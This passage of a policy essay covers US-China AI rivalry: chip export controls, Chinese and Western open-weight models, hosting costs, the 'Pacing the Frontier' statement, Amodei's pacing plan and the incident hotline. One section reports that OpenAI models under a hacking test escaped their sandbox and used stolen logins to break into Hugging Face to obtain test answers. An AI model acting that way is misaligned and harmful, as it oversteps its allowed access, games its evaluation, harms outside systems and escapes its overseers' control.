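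The essay also predicted that the controls would keep blocking international work on AI safety. That prediction now looks too strong, given the recent steps towards a hotline for AI incidents. The essay's proposals include regular talks between the two governments and looser controls on chips for running models, as a way to build trust.

Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory of Technological Power* makes a more moderate case. It accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment still delay China and may buy time. But it argues that the controls can't determine who leads in AI, because developers worldwide now build on models that anyone can download. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen. The article recommends that America compete by attracting engineers,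 funding research, working with allies and continuing to publish its own open-weight models.

This is an argument for doing more than denying access, and someone who supports chip controls could accept nearly all of it. Downloads show whose models people build on, which matters for commerce and technical standards, but not who has the most capable model, which is Amodei's concern. He also claims only that controls gain time, so he and Just Security disagree mainly about how much the next few years matter.

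## The case that China or another state is the best hope for open AI

In June 2026, the US government briefly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which showed foreign customers how quickly they could lose a tool they had built on. Roberto Selbach, a Canadian software developer, published the blog post *谢谢你,中国! (Thank you, China!)* (2026) on 1 July, Canada Day. He argued that if Chinese laboratories had also kept their models closed, a few American companies and an increasingly hostile American government could have decided who gets to build modern software.

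The argument goes like this. The best models are closed, so their owners, or the owners' government, can refuse service to anyone. Nobody can withdraw an open model once its weights are on other people's machines. But training a strong model is expensive, and a company that gives one away earns little from it, so the only developers likely to do so are those that gain by undercutting the American leaders. Chinese companies do, and they already publish the best open weights.

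In *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, the blogger Ben Werdmuller writes that American export controls left Chinese companies with enough compute to train models but not enough to serve customers around the world. Many Western organisations also can't legally send certain data to Chinese servers. Publishing a model's weights gets round both problems, because customers run the model on their own hardware. It also drives down the price of the product that OpenAI and Anthropic depend on for revenue.

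### Praise for China and praise for rivalry

Selbach calls his post a "pragmatic look at power dynamics," and his argument does not depend on Chinese goodwill toward Canadians. He writes that Chinese companies chose to "weaponize open weights" and that American chip controls helped push them into it. Werdmuller has serious concerns that Chinese models reflect their government's views, and he would rather have open technology run in the public interest.

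Andrew Ng, who co-founded the AI laboratory Google Brain and was later chief scientist at Baidu, accepts most of the argument but rejects its conclusion. In *China’s Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Gardels reports that Ng called the release of open weights a "brilliant move" by Chinese companies and said that African countries use Chinese models far more than American ones. Ng also said that the June cut-off had sent governments looking for open models because "no one can take it away from them." But he worries about the effect on American influence, since a model's answer to a question about Tiananmen Square depends on who made it. In a July 2025 letter, *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, he had already urged democracies to invest in open science and build their own models.

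António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, came closest to praising China's intentions. He told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "the open source strategy of China is an enormous global success" (United Nations, *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, 2026). He also praised Chinese "commitment and leadership" and described China's new international AI organisation as a natural next step. Some of this praise may have been courtesy to his hosts. In the same speech he said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI, so he wasn't proposing to leave its governance to China.

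The version based on rivalry is stronger because it doesn't depend on trusting the Chinese government. But it implies that the releases will last only as long as they suit the companies making them.

Werdmuller himself says that customers can switch between ChatGPT and Claude with very little effort, which weakens the fear of a corporate monopoly. If he is right, no single company can control who uses AI, because a customer whom Anthropic refuses can go to OpenAI. But Washington can bind every American company at once, and it ordered the cut-off in June. The fear of Washington is therefore better founded than the fear of Anthropic or OpenAI.

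### What a download gives its owner

Someone who downloads a model can keep it for good, run it offline and alter it, but the copy doesn't improve with time. Selbach gave GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 as examples of models that nobody could take away. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 about two weeks after his post, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 18 August, according to Lambert (2026) in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*. Canadians still had the old models, but they needed the Chinese companies to publish the new ones.

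A downloaded model also needs somewhere to run. Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, gives a simple way to estimate the memory: multiply the number of weights by the number of bits each one takes up, then divide by eight, because a byte has eight bits. A trillion weights at 8 bits each take 1,000 gigabytes. At 4 bits each they take 500. Dividing by the memory of one chip and rounding up gives the smallest number of Nvidia chips that can hold the model:

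| Model | Weights fill | H100 (80 GB) | H200 (141 GB) | B300 (288 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1,000 GB | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 trillion weights at 4 bits | 500 GB | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion) at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | 18 | 10 | 5 |
| Apertus (70 billion) at 16 bits | 140 GB | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Storing a model's weights in fewer bits usually makes the model somewhat worse. Moonshot avoided this by rounding Kimi K3's weights to 4 bits during training, so the model learned to work with the rounded weights. Older chips such as the H100 can load the 4-bit weights but have to expand them before calculating, which saves memory but doesn't increase speed. Retraining the model for a new purpose requires more precision, and at 16 bits per weight Kimi K3 would fill 5,600 gigabytes.

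Kimi K3's mixture-of-experts design reduces the calculation the model needs, but not the memory. For every token, which is a word or a piece of one, the model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or blocks of weights. The next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay loaded. The real files are also bigger than the formula suggests. AMD (2026), Nvidia's rival, found that they take up 1,560 gigabytes, because Moonshot left some of the weights at 16 bits. AMD ran the model on eight of its own 288-gigabyte chips. Each chip held 205 gigabytes of weights and needed roughly 15 more to handle a text of a million tokens, which left some of its memory free.

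Renting eight similar AMD chips costs about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, whether or not anyone is using them. A business can instead pay for Kimi K3 as a service, at $15 per million tokens it writes. Dugan, who works for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that sells both options, estimates that a heavy user might use 50 million tokens a month. That would cost at most $750, so renting the hardware starts to make sense at around 40 heavy users. A large business would need far more than eight chips. According to the hosting company Northflank, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more for production. At the same rental price, 64 chips would cost about $222,000 a month.

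A government or a bank can easily afford that, but most individuals can't, so they'll use a copy that somebody else hosts. Open weights still help them, because many companies can host the same model and compete for their business. But DigitalOcean's chips suited to Kimi K3 are in Atlanta, Richmond and Kansas City, so a Canadian who rents them could still lose access if Washington ordered it. A Canadian could avoid that risk by using chips in Canada, but Nvidia and AMD are both American companies, so downloading a Chinese model ends the dependence on Anthropic and OpenAI but not on American hardware.

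Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, thinks the weights matter less than people suppose. He argues in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) that power is moving to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what it can see, remember and do. With different harnesses, the same open model could run a scam-call operation or a nurses' advice line. If American companies own the best harnesses, users with free weights may still find it hard to leave those companies. Mozilla makes open-source AI tools, so it stands to gain from this view, but a test in Zurich partly supports the argument. An assistant built on Apertus gave the wrong figure for the city's population, partly because its search software had failed to pick the latest source.

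### Who uses open models, and who gets paid

In July 2026 Mozilla reported that open models do about a third of real-world AI work and collect about 4% of the revenue. That low revenue helps explain why so few companies give away their best models. The one-third figure is less reliable. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* describes it as a share of tokens, and Mozilla took its usage data from the routing service OpenRouter. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report for a share of only 20%.

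If open models process a third of all tokens but earn 4% of the revenue, closed models earn about twelve times as much per token, or about six times as much if the open share of tokens is 20%. Either way, customers are paying much more for closed models than they would for open ones, which suggests that they still find closed models better or easier to use.

Difficulty of use seems to be one reason developers deploy open models less often than closed ones. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers use open models, but only 51% have put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63% for closed models. The firm that ran the survey blamed a lack of mature tools and support. Quality also matters, at least for hard tasks. On a test of coding agents in the Mozilla report, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9% (Carey, *Mozilla Report*).

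Open-weight models rose from 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in the first week of December 2025 to 78% by late November 2026, according to its *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Seven of the ten biggest open-weight developers were Chinese, and together they accounted for 83% of open-weight traffic, Phoenix Technology (凤凰网科技) reported in *OpenRouter年度报告：智能体吃掉79%的token* (2026). In one week of November, Chinese models processed 111 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens on the platform, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026).

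These figures exaggerate how much of the world's work open models do. An AI agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so it uses many tokens. In October the average agent request carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a person's. Agents accounted for 79% of November's tokens but only 21% of requests. Developers tend to give this high-volume work to cheap models. OpenRouter also says it doesn't cover the whole market, and a company that only wants Claude has little reason to use it. On the other hand, the data leave out companies that run Kimi on their own hardware.

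Chinese models may benefit even people who never use them. The average price on OpenRouter fell from 88 cents per million tokens in early January to 14 cents in late November. OpenRouter attributes 28% of that fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models.

### What other states could train

Switzerland's Apertus is the best example of a model that a public body trains and gives away. It is fully open, and anyone may use it commercially. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people had downloaded it more than four million times in its first year. The canton of Ticino is adopting it to translate official documents, including sensitive ones from its migration office. Singapore's national AI programme chose it partly because researchers can check exactly what went into it, and has adapted it for South-East Asian languages.

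But Apertus is far behind the frontier. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The largest version also trails open-weight models of its own size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Part of the reason is that its makers use only public data that copyright law lets them use. Most of the rest is a shortage of money and chips, though Apertus already takes up a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said in the announcement from CSCS that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies." It should suit someone who wants a trustworthy translator that Washington can't switch off, but it won't do the work of Fable or Mythos.

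France's Mistral is much closer. It trained Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights, in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’* (Franzen, 2026). Developers, security specialists and government authorities then had about three weeks to test a preview. Mistral kept training the model during the tests and published the weights on 29 October, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). The preview scored 38 on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro later scored 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Mistral says the finished version leads open-weight models in coding and defensive security, but it made that claim before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights.

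A model like Large 4 need not be very expensive. At the $4.76 an hour that DigitalOcean charges for each of its AMD chips, two months on 4,000 chips would come to about $28 million. This excludes staff, data, earlier experiments and failed runs, which may well cost several times as much. Even with these, the total would be small for a European government, and tiny compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a quarter. But Mistral is a company that makes money by selling AI and computing services to businesses and public bodies, so it has the same temptation as other AI companies to keep its best work closed.

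The United Arab Emirates was an early source of open models. In late 2024 Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* named the Emirati Falcon models alongside Mistral's as well-known open alternatives. By October 2026 none of the five most used developers of open models on OpenRouter was Emirati; four were Chinese and the other was Nvidia (Forlini 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). The Emirates could probably afford to catch up, since they have oil money, plenty of energy and a government that needn't wait for customers. But the best chips are American and Washington can attach conditions to their sale, so an Emirati model is exposed before its release to much the same pressure that alarmed Selbach.

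Several countries together could pay for more than any of them would alone. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, wants "middle powers" to form a coalition that builds open AI outside both Silicon Valley and China. In *Mozilla President* (Surman, 2026), he points out that Canada's national strategy prioritises open-source AI, that the European Union is changing its purchasing rules to favour it, and that Britain has announced a fund for people who build it. These policies will help companies and researchers use open models, but none of them is a plan to train one near the frontier.

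The cost is within reach. Reflection AI, an American start-up that publishes its models, has signed deals for $7.3 billion of compute, which ten governments could match for $730 million each. They would also have to agree on who runs the laboratory, where the chips go and whether to publish a model that turned out to be good at hacking. A few months later, they would have to agree on all of this again for the next model. Governments have built particle accelerators together, but those stay useful for longer than an AI model does.

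### American open models

Selbach's argument assumes that American companies have closed off access to their models, which was a fair description in July but is less accurate now. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights. Lambert, who writes a newsletter on open models, judged it the strongest American open model by a wide margin. He ranked it above GLM 5.2 but below GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. In the same month Reflection announced Beam, a model that performs about as well as GLM 5.2 in Reflection's own tests. Lambert estimated that the two models had roughly halved the gap between the best American and Chinese open models. Without them, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one.

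Companies outside China also have reasons to give models away. Nvidia sells chips for running models, so it gains when models are free. It makes its own open model, Nemotron, and has invested in Reflection. In July Jensen Huang promoted an open letter from 35 companies, including Microsoft and Palantir, that warned Washington against restricting open models too heavily. Meta makes its money from advertising and can use an open model to hurt its competitors. Reflection has investors, a $25 billion valuation and agreements to supply the Departments of Energy and War. These companies' reasons are self-interested, as are those of the Chinese companies in Werdmuller's account.

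American openness has limits. Meta keeps its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. The licence for Muse Spark Open requires products to display "Built with Muse", sets rules on acceptable use, and requires any company with revenue above $20 million a month to negotiate a separate licence before putting the model in a product. Lambert expects many people to ignore these terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 also has revenue limits, so such restrictions aren't unique to American companies.

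For a Canadian who fears that Washington could cut off access, an American model whose weights are already public is just as safe as a Chinese one, because nobody can recall either. The risk is that future American models won't be released openly. In 2024 Congress considered a bill, the ENFORCE Act, that could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing open weights. That November Michael McCaul, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the bill was necessary, after news that Chinese researchers, some of them linked to the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. Only two years ago, then, Chinese researchers were using American open models, and the leading supplier of open AI could change again.

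The best open model currently comes from China, but many users don't need the best one. Lambert finds that Western open models get far more use than Chinese models of the same size and ability, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. If that pattern holds, Western developers could win back a good part of the market without catching up completely, and China would be one of several sources of open models.

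## The case for negotiated limits, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed

Chip controls, chip sales and open weights affect who can use powerful AI, but they do little to prevent an AI from acting against its developer's wishes. Advocates of negotiated limits think this danger is serious enough that America and China should agree on how fast to develop the most capable models.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an example. It had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model in a closed-off environment. The models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the open internet and used stolen login details to get into Hugging Face's systems. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did this to get the answers to the test. The damage was small, and Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself.

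A much more capable AI that behaved this way would threaten Beijing as much as Washington, so each government has a reason to want the other's laboratories to be careful. But a company that spends an extra six months on testing gives its competitors six months to overtake it, and the same goes for countries. Everyone therefore moves faster than they would like. Nobody can fix this alone, but they could slow down together if each could check that the others were doing it.

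How much anyone should give up for such an agreement depends on how likely a disaster is, which nobody knows. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Mok (2026) points out in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* that experts' figures of this kind are personal estimates. Hubinger's expertise gives his estimate some weight, but two rival governments are unlikely to base a treaty on it. They could more easily agree to prevent incidents like the Hugging Face attack, which has already happened.

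### The Pacing the Frontier statement

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their only request was that the US government back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means controlling how fast AI builds its own successors. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they worried that by the time governments needed such tools, it would be too late to start building them.

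Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, gives the full text and a count of the signatures on the first evening. By then, 546 people from Anthropic had signed (about 10% of its workforce), along with 350 from OpenAI (3%) and 199 from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind (2%). The Institute for Progress, an American think tank known as IFP, later put the total at over 1,300. The signatories are a small share of each company's staff, but many are senior, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously absent, and none of the companies that Mowshowitz lists is Chinese.

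Many people signed the statement, but they hold different views on slowing AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that they don't want a pause. But Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both views are consistent with the statement, which calls only for having the option.

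Nate Soares thinks they gave up too much to get this breadth. He runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to postpone superintelligent AI, possibly for decades. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either current models hacking other companies or future models wiping out humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things might get.

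That seems right for a petition, but negotiators of an agreement with China would have to specify exactly what they are limiting. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified level of capability. Washington and Beijing would have to choose a level and a way of measuring it, and choose again as models improved. The same post suggests that the US might do well to begin with rules for its own companies.

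### Amodei's plan

On 12 September Amodei went further than the statement he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should already be slowing down. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group of AI agents, as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, could take over the internet. He had changed his mind since 2023, when, he argued, a pause would have wasted time because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He called the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and said researchers could now make good use of the time.

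His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this straight away.
2. Leading companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. America and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

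The second step needs the government's help, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the essay the same day. Mok says their messages almost seemed coordinated.

Amodei attaches strict conditions to the third step. He insists on rigorous verification, because China would gain a geopolitical advantage if America sharply limited its own AI in the belief that China would do the same, and China didn't. He also wants any global slowdown, at least in the near term, to protect the lead of America and its allies, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Meanwhile, he would tighten the limits on China's access to chips and models. Global Times quotes him as saying that these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the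 next 3-5 years".

In his second essay, in November, Amodei again asked Washington to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had by then advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Most of the essay concerned American law. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a way to pace the frontier. He also endorsed three bills on chip controls, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

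In the same essay Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On 6 December he wrote that the American industry should not pause alone but should join a global pause that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reported that he put the chance of China joining at "very low", adding "but we should try". These statements conflict less than they seem to, because one of his reasons for calling a pause undesirable was that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and a verified pause that bound China would remove that reason.

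### How far America could slow down alone

Under Amodei's rule, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (胡, 2026), Hu Xijin, a former editor of Global Times and the harshest Chinese critic of Amodei's essay, puts Chinese models level with the best American ones, or "only three to six months" behind. Hu has a patriotic interest in a small number, but if the lead is three to six months, America could gain only that much time by using it up. In his December post, Amodei hoped to gain at least one to two years for safety work. The remaining six to 21 months would have to come from slowing China, either by agreement or by denying it chips and models.

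Amodei evidently expects more from denial than from negotiation. According to *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조* (정, 2026), a report by the Korean news site iNews24, he named chip controls, action against distillation and better security at laboratories as the practical ways to gain time. His plan is therefore mostly denial, with negotiation worth trying as well. A reader who doubts that chip controls can slow China for long should either want much more effort put into negotiation or expect the plan to gain much less time.

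He did suggest that Beijing might slow down by itself for one reason, that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. The Party does worry about what AI tells people, and since 2023 Chinese rules have required public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". But those rules restrict what a model may say, and a developer can comply with them without limiting how capable the model is.

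David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, thought the companies were making excuses. He said that if OpenAI and Anthropic really believed their models were dangerous, they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that giving up some performance for reliability would be good business. He has a point, as Anthropic has since postponed training a model by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait after it develops a new generation. But these delays are short, and customers who will pay for a more reliable model may not accept a much longer wait.

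### What China would get

Xiang Ligang, the technology commentator who accused Anthropic of commercial motives, also found the third step contradictory, because Amodei admits that global pacing needs China's cooperation yet wants to restrict China's chips and widen America's lead. Hu makes a similar complaint, though he grants that Amodei sincerely wants to reduce the risk. Hu thinks the slowdown would both give American companies time to control their AI agents and hold back cheap Chinese competitors.

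A deal on these terms may be possible. A country in second place might prefer staying there safely to chasing a leader that is about to lose control of its own AI. But Chinese leaders would have to believe the danger is that great, and the warning would come from an American company that says it wants to beat them. If they also think they are three months from catching up, they have little reason to accept second place permanently. The offer would appeal to them more if American companies, while ahead, accepted tighter limits than Chinese companies, but Amodei's rule about protecting the lead excludes this.

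China might also want chips, and opponents of talks fear that Beijing would use the talks to win concessions on them. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that Washington had made renewed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China part of a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets. A government that trades chips for magnets might also trade them for promises about safety, which are much harder to check than deliveries of magnets. Amodei would keep export controls out of the negotiations, which protects America from a bad deal but leaves it with less to offer.

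The essay's wording also caused trouble. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", and that Chinese projects would run risks "that US companies are carefully preventing". But the essay describes the OpenAI attack and mentions similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic, so its own examples of AI escaping control are American. Bauschard sees a deeper inconsistency. He argues that Amodei treats AI as something that may escape human control when discussing safety, but as an obedient weapon of the Communist Party when discussing China. This is a little unfair, since Amodei says that Chinese projects would be dangerous whether or not they lost control of their AI. Still, it matters less which country's laboratory develops advanced AI first if loss of control is a serious risk.

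A policy adviser's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), makes a practical objection. It cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats, though the writer concedes that the study was about the public, not leaders. China's government reacted angrily to the essay by Anthropic's chief executive, as ABC News reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). But the essay didn't end diplomacy, since a Chinese state visit to Washington went ahead that same month.

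### Whether the industry is writing its own rules

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want him in charge of the remedy. Anthropic was leading the race, and a leader gains if everybody agrees to stop. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Chamath Palihapitiya, an American investor, went further and accused Amodei of wanting to end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

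The November essay weakens this charge. Amodei asked for binding law, said that states should mostly be free to pass stricter rules than Congress, and opposed letting companies escape liability by complying with AI legislation. Someone trying to write lenient rules for himself would be unlikely to ask for these things. But a rich company can afford evaluators and audits more easily than a start-up can, so Anthropic might gain from strict rules even if it drafted none of them.

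Nolan reports that companies want neutral, government-backed guidance because no rival would take one company's word that it had slowed down. Beijing has even less reason to believe such a claim. Only the US government can make a commitment for all American laboratories. But on 13 September, the day after the first essay, Trump opposed slowing down and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to 观察者网.

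### What Beijing asks for

Chinese leaders have talked about controlling AI for years, so an American who raises the subject isn't introducing an unfamiliar idea. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test and assess its risks. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the Party's leading body, that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems.

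But Xi's initiative also objected to countries using technological monopolies and sanctions to hold others back, an obvious reference to export controls. Beijing holds that safety and access to technology should be discussed together. Xi repeated this position in Shanghai in July 2026, when he called for open source and sharing. Amodei wants to discuss safety without including chips. An agreement would require one side to give way, or would have to address a danger to both countries so plain that neither would delay the agreement over chips.

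### What the two governments have agreed

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments' summaries of the meeting included the nuclear point, so neither can easily claim that the other invented it.

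The understanding was political, with no inspections or penalties. Washington gained a matching statement from China and gave up nothing, because it had already promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The understanding doesn't cover the risk that a leader who controls the final decision relies on an AI that wrongly detects incoming missiles.

The Beijing summit of May 2026 did not slow AI development. Two months later, the employees' paper Pacing the Frontier still said that the world lacked the tools to control the pace of development.

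In September, during the Chinese state visit, the White House announced its steps towards the hotline for AI incidents. It could stop either government from mistaking an AI's unplanned attack for a deliberate one by the other. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, Beijing would have wanted to know quickly that nobody in Washington had ordered it.

The Hugging Face case also shows how a hotline can fail. OpenAI took days to connect the intrusion to its own test, and a government can't report an incident that its companies haven't noticed or haven't disclosed. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to report incidents, which would help, but China would need something similar in its own laboratories. A hotline also doesn't limit what either country builds. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 and took another nine years to reach their first agreement to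 limit long-range missiles. A similar wait would be too long for America and China if Amodei is right that the next three to five years matter most.

IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare verification methods. This would be a modest next step that wouldn't require either country to slow down.

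Discussions in Shenzhen in November 2026 concerned "minimum guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions. These terms cover far more than nuclear weapons, but they are much less definite. Human involvement could mean an officer approving a machine-generated list of fifty targets or studying each target for an hour. Until the two militaries specify which they mean, each can claim to comply without changing what it does.

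Trump rejected global rules for AI in the same week, as his administration had before. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, told the UN Security Council that America totally rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. This position is less at odds with the talk in Shenzhen than it seems, because a president can dislike worldwide rules and still want an understanding with one rival. The hotline involves only two governments, as did the nuclear understanding.

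Beijing prefers the United Nations, where it can count on more support. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who write a yearly report on AI's capabilities and risks, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. Neither can bind a government, and both deal only with civilian AI. Washington still objected. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

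## Do export controls limit China's computing power?

Washington can withhold chips without Beijing's consent, so export controls are much quicker than a treaty, but they achieve nothing unless they greatly reduce the compute available to Chinese developers. They probably do. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States has about six times as much installed compute as Chinese firms can use, and Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power a year as Nvidia. Chinese companies still get around the controls, mostly by renting American chips in other countries.

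### How the rules measure a chip

BIS decides which AI chips need an export licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

A chip can do roughly twice as many calculations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. TPP multiplies the speed by the number of bits, which gives about the same score either way, so a seller can't change the score by quoting a different format. Nvidia's H20 does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. The H200 does about 989 trillion, for a TPP of roughly 15,800. The H20 scores about half the threshold of 4,800 that BIS adopted in October 2023, and the H200 scores more than three times the threshold.

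TPP leaves out memory, which matters a great deal for running a model. To generate each word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculations. Nvidia designed the H20 with low processing power but very fast memory. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the H20 is arguably better than an H100 at serving users, although its TPP is only 15% of the H100's.

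Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so the United States relies on its Foreign Direct Product Rule to restrict them. Under this rule, it claims control over goods that foreign factories make with American technology, as Chung explains in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*.

When an export requires a licence, BIS can either presume that it will refuse or judge each application on its merits. Switching from the first policy to the second can open a market without any change to the threshold.

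### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rule, in October 2022, covered chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. A chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on its chips without reducing their computing power, and sold these versions to China as the A800 and H800. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the following year.

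ChinaTalk calls these chips barely downgraded, but Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said that American restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Although he had a motive to complain, slow connections between chips do hinder training when thousands of them work on one model.

In October 2023 BIS stopped using connection speed as a test, which brought both chips under the controls. It also began to require a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, even when the buyer was in another country, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS restated this requirement in its May 2026 *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20 and sold about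 1.5 million of them to China before Washington restricted that chip too, in April 2025.

In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licences and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

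The biggest loosening came in January 2026, when BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse applications to sell China the H200 and similar chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in the Federal Register, limited an exporter's sales of a chip to China and Macau to half of what it shipped to American users. Buyers also had to stop unauthorised customers from using the chips remotely. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, doubted that anyone could check this inside China, where an owner can move chips or hide behind a shell company.

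The Institute for Progress estimated that the rule could allow China to import up to a million H200 chips, with four times the computing power of the chips China could make that year. Epoch AI later published a much higher estimate of Huawei's output, about equal to a million H200s. Doubling China's supply of new computing power would still have mattered a great deal, but Beijing blocked most of the imports.

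### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed most of the remote access gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to BIS's announcement.

The licence requirement applies when an exporter knows that a data centre will supply Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is the combined TPP of about 760 H200s, or 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Mistral trained its Large 4 model on about 4,000 Nvidia chips, so the limit is well below what a large training run needs.

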